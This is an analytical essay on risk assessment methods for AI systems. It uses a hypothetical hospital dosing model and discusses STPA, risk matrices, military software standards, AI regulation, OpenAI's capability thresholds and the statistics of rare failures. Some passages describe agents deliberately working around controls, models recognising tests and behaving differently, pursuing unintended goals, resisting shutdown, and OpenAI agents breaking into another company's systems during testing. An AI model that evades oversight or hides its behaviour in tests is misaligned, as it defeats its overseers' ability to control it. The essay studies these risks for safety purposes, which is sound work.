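- **A new model arrives overnight.** The safeguards still suit the old one.
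- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until reviewers use them to judge its next piece of work.
- **Explanations influence reviewers.** A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

Probabilistic analysts would recognise two of these. Safeguards that loosen together are a slow common-cause failure, and the influenced reviewer resembles the nurse who trusts a pharmacist's approval. An event tree could include both once someone had thought of them, and FRAM helps analysts decide where to look for them.

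The team discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards the team had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. This shows some willingness to reject weak results, but the team had no observations to test the four patterns it kept. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but public documents mostly describe how a company intends the work to be done.

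### An agent that works against its controllers

FRAM also assumes that the people and machines in a system perform as well as they can under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to get around the controls would violate this assumption. The four patterns could occur without such an agent, but they offer little guidance on how to handle one. Carlucci and colleagues had to change FRAM's assumption that technology varies little in how it performs, because AI agents vary a great deal.

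STAMP, the theory behind STPA, can account for a hostile agent more easily, because it can treat resistance to control as another cause of inadequate control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, uses this idea to build a table of prompts for analysts. It considers a person in charge of a system that contains an AI model, and examines how the AI could make each part of the control loop go wrong.

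In some of the resulting scenarios, the model pursues goals its designers did not intend, or behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Many others are about people. A company may refuse to switch off a system because its revenue depends on it, or managers may relax safety rules after a few years without accidents, taking this as proof that the rules were unnecessary. Someone who runs an AI system can read the table from hazards back to causes, while a policymaker can start from a feature of AI, such as deception, and see which hazards it contributes to.

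A hostile agent can be hard to design against even after an analysis has named it as a cause, because an agent with its own goals might respond to a new constraint by looking for a way around it. The analyst would then have to repeat the analysis with the agent's likely response in mind, as a security analyst does with a human attacker. By contrast, once the Mars Polar Lander's engineers knew about the false touchdown signal, they could have written a requirement to ignore it, and the landing legs would not have responded by producing a different signal.

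The December 2025 team tried their table on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply, but they had written both the table and the case. They did not compare the table with other methods. They also left out systems with several interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, and systems in which an AI model is the controller.

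The team leaves open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, there would be no adequate control structure to draw. The team replies that trying to draw one could still help designers realise that they should not build the system. This depends on the analyst noticing the problem, since a diagram can contain an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the AI system would obey the command.

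### Checking the findings

Of these four studies, only PHASE drew on conversations with people building the systems. None of the four measured whether accidents became rarer after an analysis. The sepsis and insulin systems were still in development, the intelligence agency was hypothetical, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice.

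Confirming that a hazard occurs is easier than showing that an analysis prevents accidents. The hospital could check whether pharmacists approve drafts based on old weights by searching its records for approvals that came after a weight had changed. To find out whether blocking such orders makes patients safer, it would have to introduce the block on only some wards, then compare both overdoses and late medicines across wards. This could take years because serious overdoses are rare.

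Carlucci and colleagues recommend the easier kind of check for AI companies. A company could track the number and age of exceptions to its access rules, or how much code agents produce compared with how much its reviewers can handle. If exceptions accumulate while review capacity stays flat, the drift that the FRAM analysis suggested is probably happening. Current regulation mostly requires companies to describe their safeguards rather than report such figures. Because some details could help attackers, the team proposes publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

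The same records would help a company decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because severity and likelihood estimates based only on public documents would look more precise than they were. They leave the ranking to analysts inside a company, who could use its incident history to judge how often each problem arises. Unlike Leveson and Thomas, they object to estimating likelihood without data, not to using likelihood at all.

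## Rules that combine likelihood, severity and fixed limits

The hospital could estimate how many overdoses get past its checks and also program its ordering software to refuse any dose above a set maximum. Regulators in older industries often combine the two methods, using probabilities to compare most risks and fixed requirements for a few outcomes they refuse to accept. Touzet and colleagues found some mixture of the two in all five industries they reviewed, and they argue from this that rules for advanced AI should combine them too.

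### Deterministic safety analysis

Deterministic safety analysis checks that a system withstands a fixed set of severe scenarios, without requiring an estimate of how likely they are. Nuclear engineers call these scenarios design-basis accidents. In one, a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor suddenly breaks. The engineers assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. They may also assume that the plant starts in a bad state or that operators respond late. They then calculate from physical laws how hot the fuel would get, and the plant passes if the temperature stays within a fixed limit.

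The pessimistic assumptions provide a margin of safety, since a plant that survives the worst case should cope with milder ones. Probabilistic analysts try to make realistic estimates instead, because exaggerating the estimate for one scenario would distort its comparison with the others.

The hospital could choose as its design-basis accident a draft with ten times the right dose, on a night when the pharmacist approves everything. The system passes if no patient can receive more than the maximum dose. If only the nurse is left to catch the error, the system fails, because nurses miss some overdoses. If the ordering software blocks every order above the maximum, the system passes, and an engineer can confirm this by checking a short piece of code without knowing anything about the model. But the maximum has to be right. The child who received 150 mg would still have been overdosed, because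 the table of maximums ignored body weight.

Deterministic analysis of nuclear plants does not show that the probability of a severe accident is zero. A plant that passes can survive the listed accidents with one further failure, but the test does not cover two further failures or unlisted accidents. Touzet and colleagues say that some AI harms would be so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that deterministic proofs suit these cases. They also say that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict the kind of combined failures that occurred at Three Mile Island.

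### Five industries

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fuel temperature and radiation stay within limits in every design-basis accident | Frequency of core damage, then of a radioactive release, then of harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft can still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ranking of hazards by likelihood and severity |
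| Finance | Stress tests against set scenarios, such as a severe recession | Size of loss that a bank will not exceed on, say, 95% of days |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known software flaws | Expected losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

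The submarine programme relies on fixed requirements more than any of the others. Its inspectors accept only facts verifiable by observation, measurement or test, so they do not certify a submarine on the basis of a probabilistic assessment. Banks rely mostly on probabilities. If a portfolio has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day, that figure does not show how much it could lose on the other 5% of days. Banks can calculate the average loss on those days, and supervisors add stress tests.

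Touzet and colleagues conclude that every sector combines deterministic guarantees for unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. Their evidence supports this for reactors, aircraft and submarines. The conclusion is doubtful for the other two sectors, because a severity score is not a guarantee and a bank that passes a stress test can still fail in a different crisis. The review also shows that mixtures are common in industries with strong safety records or heavy regulation, but it does not show that the mixtures made those industries safer. Aviation offers some evidence on that point. From the late 1990s, its regulators stopped relying mainly on compliance with design rules, because the rules were not preventing accidents caused by interactions between people, procedures and technology.

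### Fixed limits on an opaque model

A deterministic analysis requires a finite list of accidents and a theory that predicts how the system will respond to each. Touzet and colleagues argue that neither exists for current AI models. People can use a general-purpose model in too many settings to list, and it can develop abilities its developers did not expect, so no list of accidents stays complete. A model may also find ways around a rule, for example by meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Nobody can stage a real loss of control to see how the system behaves.

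All three problems are worse because developers fit a model's billions of parameters to data, rather than designing it part by part, and find out afterwards what it can do. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into provably safe AI systems and into methods for understanding the inner workings of existing ones.

In the meantime, engineers can set fixed limits on what surrounds the model, as the hospital does with its maximum dose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, commits the company to training its most advanced models without live internet access. Like a design-basis requirement, the rule applies however well a model behaves. It is weaker than the hospital's dose limit because a capable model can attack the barrier. OpenAI has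 its strongest models try to break out, but those attempts may not predict what a stronger model could do.

A barrier also works only if the harm has to cross it. When a criminal asks a publicly available model how to attack a power grid, the dangerous output is ordinary text, which has no simple equivalent of a maximum dose.

### The risk matrix

Where assessors lack precise figures, they often rate hazards with a risk matrix. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, contains a widely used one:

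| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident is one that could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A marginal one could make someone miss at least a day of work, or cause $100,000 to $1 million in damage. "Probable" means that the accident will occur several times in the life of an item, "occasional" that it is likely to occur at some time, and "remote" that it is unlikely but possible.

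Suppose the hospital uses its system for ten years, with one harmful order a year, and one harmful order in a hundred kills the patient. About ten patients will be injured, a frequency the matrix calls "probable". Most will spend five extra days in hospital, which is closest to "marginal" severity, so the rating is Serious. The chance of at least one death is about 10%, which is "remote", and a death is "catastrophic", so that rating is also Serious. An assessor who combined the severity of a death with the frequency of any injury would get High, so the hospital has to specify which accident it is rating.

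If the pharmacist's approval sways the nurses, there are five harmful orders a year and the chance of a death rises to about 40%. An assessor who calls that "likely to occur at some time" will rate it High, while one who calls it "unlikely but possible" will rate it Serious.

### Critics of the matrix

The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, objects among other things that they can put very different risks in the same cell and rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the hospital defines "remote" as a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million is then rated Serious, although the expected loss is only $20. A 0.8% chance of losing $900,000 is rated Medium, although the expected loss is $7,200. Cox showed that when more severe accidents are rarer, as in this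 example, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

Even if expected loss is the wrong measure, that would not justify giving the same rating to a 2 in a million chance and a 9 in 10,000 chance of the same $10 million loss, when one is 450 times as likely as the other. Kaplan and Garrick also rejected expected loss, and a hospital might reasonably worry more about a loss that could close it, which would justify ranking the $10 million loss higher.

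Ratings also depend on how finely the assessor divides the hazards. Under the same definitions, a 0.5% chance of a fatal overdose is "occasional" and rated High. If the assessor lists ten drugs separately, each with a 0.05% chance, all ten are "remote" and rated Serious, even though the overall chance of a fatal overdose is still 0.5%.

Leveson's objections to estimating likelihood also apply to the rows of the matrix. An assessor can play down a hazard by changing one word, since rating a possible death "improbable" instead of "occasional" moves it from High to Medium.

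The military standard partly protects against this. It never allows the risk of a catastrophic accident to be rated below Medium while the hazard exists, and training or protective equipment cannot move a hazard into the separate "eliminated" category. The standard also states that measured frequencies are preferable where they exist, and requires each programme to record any numerical definitions of its probability levels. These rules limit the damage from a careless rating, but they do not make the rating more accurate. The matrix is therefore most useful for deciding which hazards need a senior person's attention, and least useful for choosing between two hazards with similar ratings.

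### Software in the military standard

The standard treats software differently from hardware because engineers cannot estimate its reliability in the same way. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as difficult to determine "at best". Instead of likelihood, the engineer considers how much control the software has and combines this with the severity of the possible accident. The result is the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

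| Control category | What the software does | Index if the accident could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to act | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone to complete its commands, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 |
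| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and gives no safety information | 5 |

With an index of 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. With an index of 2, they don't have to analyse the code, and with 3, they don't have to analyse the design either. An index of 4, which applies to less severe accidents, requires only safety-specific testing.

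The hospital's model fits category 3 as long as the pharmacist and the nurse are independent safeguards. Category 4 would be wrong, even though the model only drafts orders, because somebody has to reject a dangerous draft to prevent an overdose. If the pharmacist and the nurse use the same faulty database, or the nurse trusts the pharmacist's approval, category 2 fits better and the index changes from 2 to 1. If managers then tell pharmacists to approve nearly everything within a minute, the model approaches category 1. The model therefore needs more scrutiny as the checks around it get weaker.

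For a language model, engineers could not fully carry out the analysis that an index of 1 requires. They can read the code that runs the model, but its behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers that nobody can read as instructions. If the work is incomplete, the standard requires the software's contribution to risk to be recorded as High. The manager must then either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. The hospital would have to follow this rule even if the model had done well in tests.

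The index does not depend on how often the software makes mistakes, so a model that errs once in 1,000 drafts gets the same index as one that errs once in 100,000. The standard says that the software table is not an assessment of risk. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a set of conference slides on the software rules, explains that engineers use the results of the analysis and testing to reassess the original hazard. They can therefore consider probability at the end, once there is some evidence for it.

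The current edition of MIL-STD-882 is an amended version from September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as active. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, it requires programmes to assess hazards from artificial intelligence. But a speaker at the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) said in slides from 2023 that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to later NDIA slides, a Defense Department group was considering in October 2024 whether to revise the standard, replace it with a civilian one, or do some of each. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement from May 2026, still cites 882E.

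### What AI rules ask for

Current AI rules also mix likelihood, severity and fixed limits, but they leave much more to the organisations they cover.

| Rule | Severity | Likelihood | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Part of the definition of risk | Part of the definition of risk | Legislators ban some uses outright |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer estimates it | The developer estimates it, in numbers or words | The developer, who must justify the choice |
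| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Legislators set the severity, and developers set their own capability thresholds |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary US guidance) | Part of the definition of risk | Part of the definition of risk | Each organisation |

The EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as the ISO/IEC guide. But its bans, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring, don't require anyone to estimate how likely a banned use is to cause harm in a particular case.

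Developers of the most capable models can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. Under the code, they model large-scale risks, estimate them and decide whether they are acceptable. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree on what those methods are. Developers must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add probability estimates to them. A developer can therefore estimate a probability without using it to set its limit.

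SB 53 defines severity with a number and likelihood with adjectives. It also covers only certain kinds of incident, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover the hospital's overdoses, even if they eventually injured more than 50 people, because each overdose is a separate incident.

The NIST framework says that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. The military standard records the risk as high when engineers have not done the required analysis. The difference matters for opaque models, because under the military rule the developer must address the missing evidence before anyone accepts the system, while NIST lets each organisation decide how to interpret it.

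None of these rules sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop. Touzet and colleagues describe one way to fill this gap, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers.

### Developers' capability thresholds

Some treaties treat a risk as intolerable regardless of its probability. Jackson and colleagues give the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples. They trace a similar idea in AI to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that links safeguards to capability levels.

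OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The economic threshold is more than a hundred times SB 53's figure for property damage, and the casualty threshold is also higher than SB 53's. An AI-enabled attack that killed 500 people could therefore be catastrophic under California law and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. The company says its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

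OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can describe how the harm would happen, which is close to the test for including a scenario in STPA. Because the capability must be measurable, a danger that nobody can yet test for is treated less formally. For example, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown is only a subject for research in this version.

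Each tracked capability has a threshold called Critical, and most of the framework's strictest rules begin there. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

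OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well as at release, and must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards need to achieve. The framework refers to likelihood by requiring OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient.

### The decision on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it decided that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws.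 In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. These rates do not measure the probability of an attack. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has software that looks for and blocks misuse. A risk estimate would have to account for both, as well as for how many attackers would try and what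 they could damage.

For this reason, Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score should inform a risk estimate but cannot replace it. The case for thresholds is that a developer can act on them sooner. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it was still unsure about the model's abilities, without having to wait for experts to agree on the probability of a disaster.

Two later decisions show that a Critical rating reveals little about likelihood. In October, OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model for office work such as processing invoices, Critical and released it to all paying ChatGPT users with Astra's safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity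 rating* (2026) reports that only a small group of vetted customers got access. The chance of harm from each model depends on its users and safeguards, and the rating describes neither. The military standard's control categories do at least change when the checks around the software change.

The thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework by August 2026, although Help Net Security still used the April 2025 version to explain Terra's rating in late October. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests.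 Before crossing a limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, this would mainly mean showing that they could still monitor the model.

Perplexity is even less directly related to harm than the result of a hacking test. It measures neither the severity nor the likelihood of an accident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

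## Whether the probability of serious AI harm can be known

A limit on the probability of harm is useful only if someone can check whether a system stays below it. The hospital's event tree predicted one harmful order in 200,000, assuming that pharmacists and nurses miss dosing errors independently. The most direct check is to use the system and count the harmful orders, but the rarer the harm, the longer this takes.

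### Counting orders without harm

Suppose every order has the same probability $p$ of harming a patient, and no order's outcome affects another's. The chance that $n$ orders in a row do no harm is then $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is 5% or less, a run of $n$ harmless orders lets the hospital say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

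The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small values of $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. For a rate of 5 in a million, the hospital needs about 600,000 harmless orders, or three years of use.

A system that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing this test by harming at least one patient in those three years. Even a system ten times safer has a 26% chance of failing. One harmful order would not prove that the system is too dangerous, but the test would then have to be extended to about 950,000 orders. Someone also has to notice the harm, which is difficult when the patients are already ill.

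Deaths are much harder to rule out. If one harmful order in a hundred is fatal, the hospital would need 60 million orders without a death, which would take 300 years. Only 3,000 drafts without a dangerous dose would show that the model's own error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the hospital's wards produce that many in under a week. Assessors can therefore measure frequent errors in a component long before they can measure the rare harms that matter most.

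### When the evidence stops applying

The calculation assumes that later orders will resemble the ones in the trial. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it. An operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert one site's figure into the other's. The hospital's three years of evidence would lose much of its value if the clinic with the old copier joined in the fourth year.

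Clustered errors also weaken the evidence. If the model gets every order for one new drug wrong, half a million harmless orders for other drugs make the trial look large but provide no evidence about this fault.

Updating the model raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time. Suppose the hospital thinks an update to the model's weights has a 90% chance of leaving the rate at 5 in a million and a 10% chance of raising it to 100 in a million. The expected rate is then 14.5 in a million, nearly three times the old figure. If the supplier updates the model every few months, the hospital will never complete a three-year trial of a single version.

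### Software that would need a million years of testing

Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But it is difficult to prove that a computer meets it.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed.

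| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. Between the first and sixth repairs, one program's probability of failure fell from 98% to 0.08% per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that common faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly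 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found one exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second. If a program received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in 16 months. The hospital's model is fairly slow, with one order every two or three minutes on average. At one second per test, 600,000 drafts would take a week. But someone would have to know the right dose for every draft, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This shortcut also works only for the model, not the whole hospital, because pharmacists and nurses can't work at test speed.

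Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, engineers have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how low a failure probability anyone can prove. They had argued only that every kind of evidence has some limit to what it can prove, and that this limit depends on the system.

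### Miles of driving

Driverless cars, whose surroundings include other drivers, pedestrians and the weather, raise the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, how safe they are.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
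| Miles to show a rate no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The last row comes from

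$$n = \lambda_1 \left( \frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1} \right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the cars' true rate. The value $z_\alpha = 1.645$ limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Suppose that without the model, doctors' orders harm patients at a rate of 5 in a million, and the hospital wants to show that its new system is 20% safer. By this formula it needs about 25 million orders, or 124 years.

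*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates like these use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the figures in the table, because the bottom two rows involve about a hundred deaths each and the row above them uses an exact formula. The objection is stronger for much safer cars. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the normal distribution would give a requirement of only 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even if nobody died.

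Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release, and suggested pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compared the crash rates of Waymo's taxis with those of human drivers. At Kalra and Paddock's national rates, human drivers would have five or six reported injuries and 13 or 14 reported crashes in 7.1 million miles, but only 0.08 deaths. Data on this scale can therefore show a large difference in crashes or injuries, but almost nothing about deaths.

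The human crash rates used for comparison have their own errors. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, want benchmarks to define clearly how severe a crash must be to count, because unclear thresholds make the human rates uncertain. Drivers don't report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimated true rate of 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. If a company reported every crash and human drivers reported half of theirs, an equally safe driverless car would appear twice as dangerous. Human rates also change over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024.

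Kusano and colleagues conclude that their crash rates, alongside other evidence, add to confidence in the cars, which is a reasonable claim for a fleet whose software keeps changing. The case shows that people can measure how often a whole AI system causes harm. They could do so here because crashes are fairly common, someone records them, and human drivers do the same job. The hospital could meet all three conditions for dosing errors.

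### Whether software failures have a rate

Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety with methods meant for random failures, because software fails through design flaws. She adds that machine learning developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

Butler and Finelli had started from much the same premise in 1993, writing that reliability is in one sense meaningless for software because a program is either correct or incorrect. But a program's inputs arrive from its surroundings in an unpredictable order, so a program with a fixed fault still produces errors at some rate, as the hospital's model does with faint photocopies. Butler and Finelli reach a conclusion close to Khlaaf's for a different reason. They think extremely low failure rates are impractical to measure because the tests would take too long. By their reasoning, higher rates can still be measured.

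Engineering standards give mixed guidance on whether failure probabilities can be known. IEC 61508 states that nobody can accurately predict the rate of systematic failures. Yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly for the most critical systems, while noting that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

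Khlaaf's point about finding faults still holds, because the hospital can't tell from a rate of 5 harmful orders in a million that the copier is responsible. But the usual alternative to measuring software is to develop it with more rigorous methods when more is at stake, and there is also little evidence for that approach. Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that the engineers who use IEC 61508 still don't agree on how reliable a system is if its developers followed the recommended practices. Khlaaf herself says that many of the techniques that build confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about its code, don't carry over to machine-learning models. An assessor who stopped counting errors would therefore lose evidence and have little to replace it with.

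### Harms that have never happened

If a type of catastrophe has never happened, we can count only the time that has passed without one. Suppose companies have used AI agents widely for two years without a catastrophic loss of control. The reasoning we used for the hospital's orders then shows, with 95% confidence, only that such catastrophes happen less than 1.5 times a year on average.

Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate. After the system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for a further time $t$ is

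$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After two quiet years, this observer gives even odds of another two. Hardly anyone who thinks about AI starts from complete ignorance, but the formula shows how little evidence the quiet years provide. Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on other knowledge or on assumptions. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they more or less believed that already.

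Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to a developer's record. If all of the developer's previous $n$ projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the next will succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a company that has released eight AI models without a disaster, this probability is 90%. Even this figure assumes that the next model is like the previous eight, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI, since developers release new models largely because the new models can do things the old ones could not.

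*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives three reasons for not estimating the probability of a loss of control. There is no established way to divide a loss of control into quantifiable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still immature. Companies could count lesser incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from those counts, they would need to know how many minor incidents occur for each severe one. A hospital can estimate that ratio from long experience of overdoses, but nobody has such experience with AI agents.

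### Inputs chosen by an adversary

There are more records of deliberate misuse. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that analysts of cyber attacks have decades of records and a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take. But an error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. Someone who wanted to harm the hospital's patients and knew about the faint photocopies would send only those, and every draft would be dangerous. The measured error rate would no longer apply, even though the model hadn't changed. It would also not apply to an AI model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

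Past attacks are also becoming a less useful guide. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage the attacks caused, which makes it hard to check whether a risk model would have predicted past losses. As more criminals use AI, fewer attacks without it will be available as a baseline, so analysts may have to rely on uplift studies instead.

### The dispute over numbers

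Some safety engineers would rather not use probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who think that asking for such figures wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. The record of earlier claims gives this view some support. In his 2025 slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini says that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

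Forecasters can earn trust on questions that are resolved often. If someone gives a 20% probability to each of a hundred events and about twenty of them happen, their forecasts deserve some weight. Forecasts of a catastrophe can't be tested this way. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by less than 1%, so it would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores might carry over to catastrophes, but nobody could confirm that in time for the forecasts to be useful.

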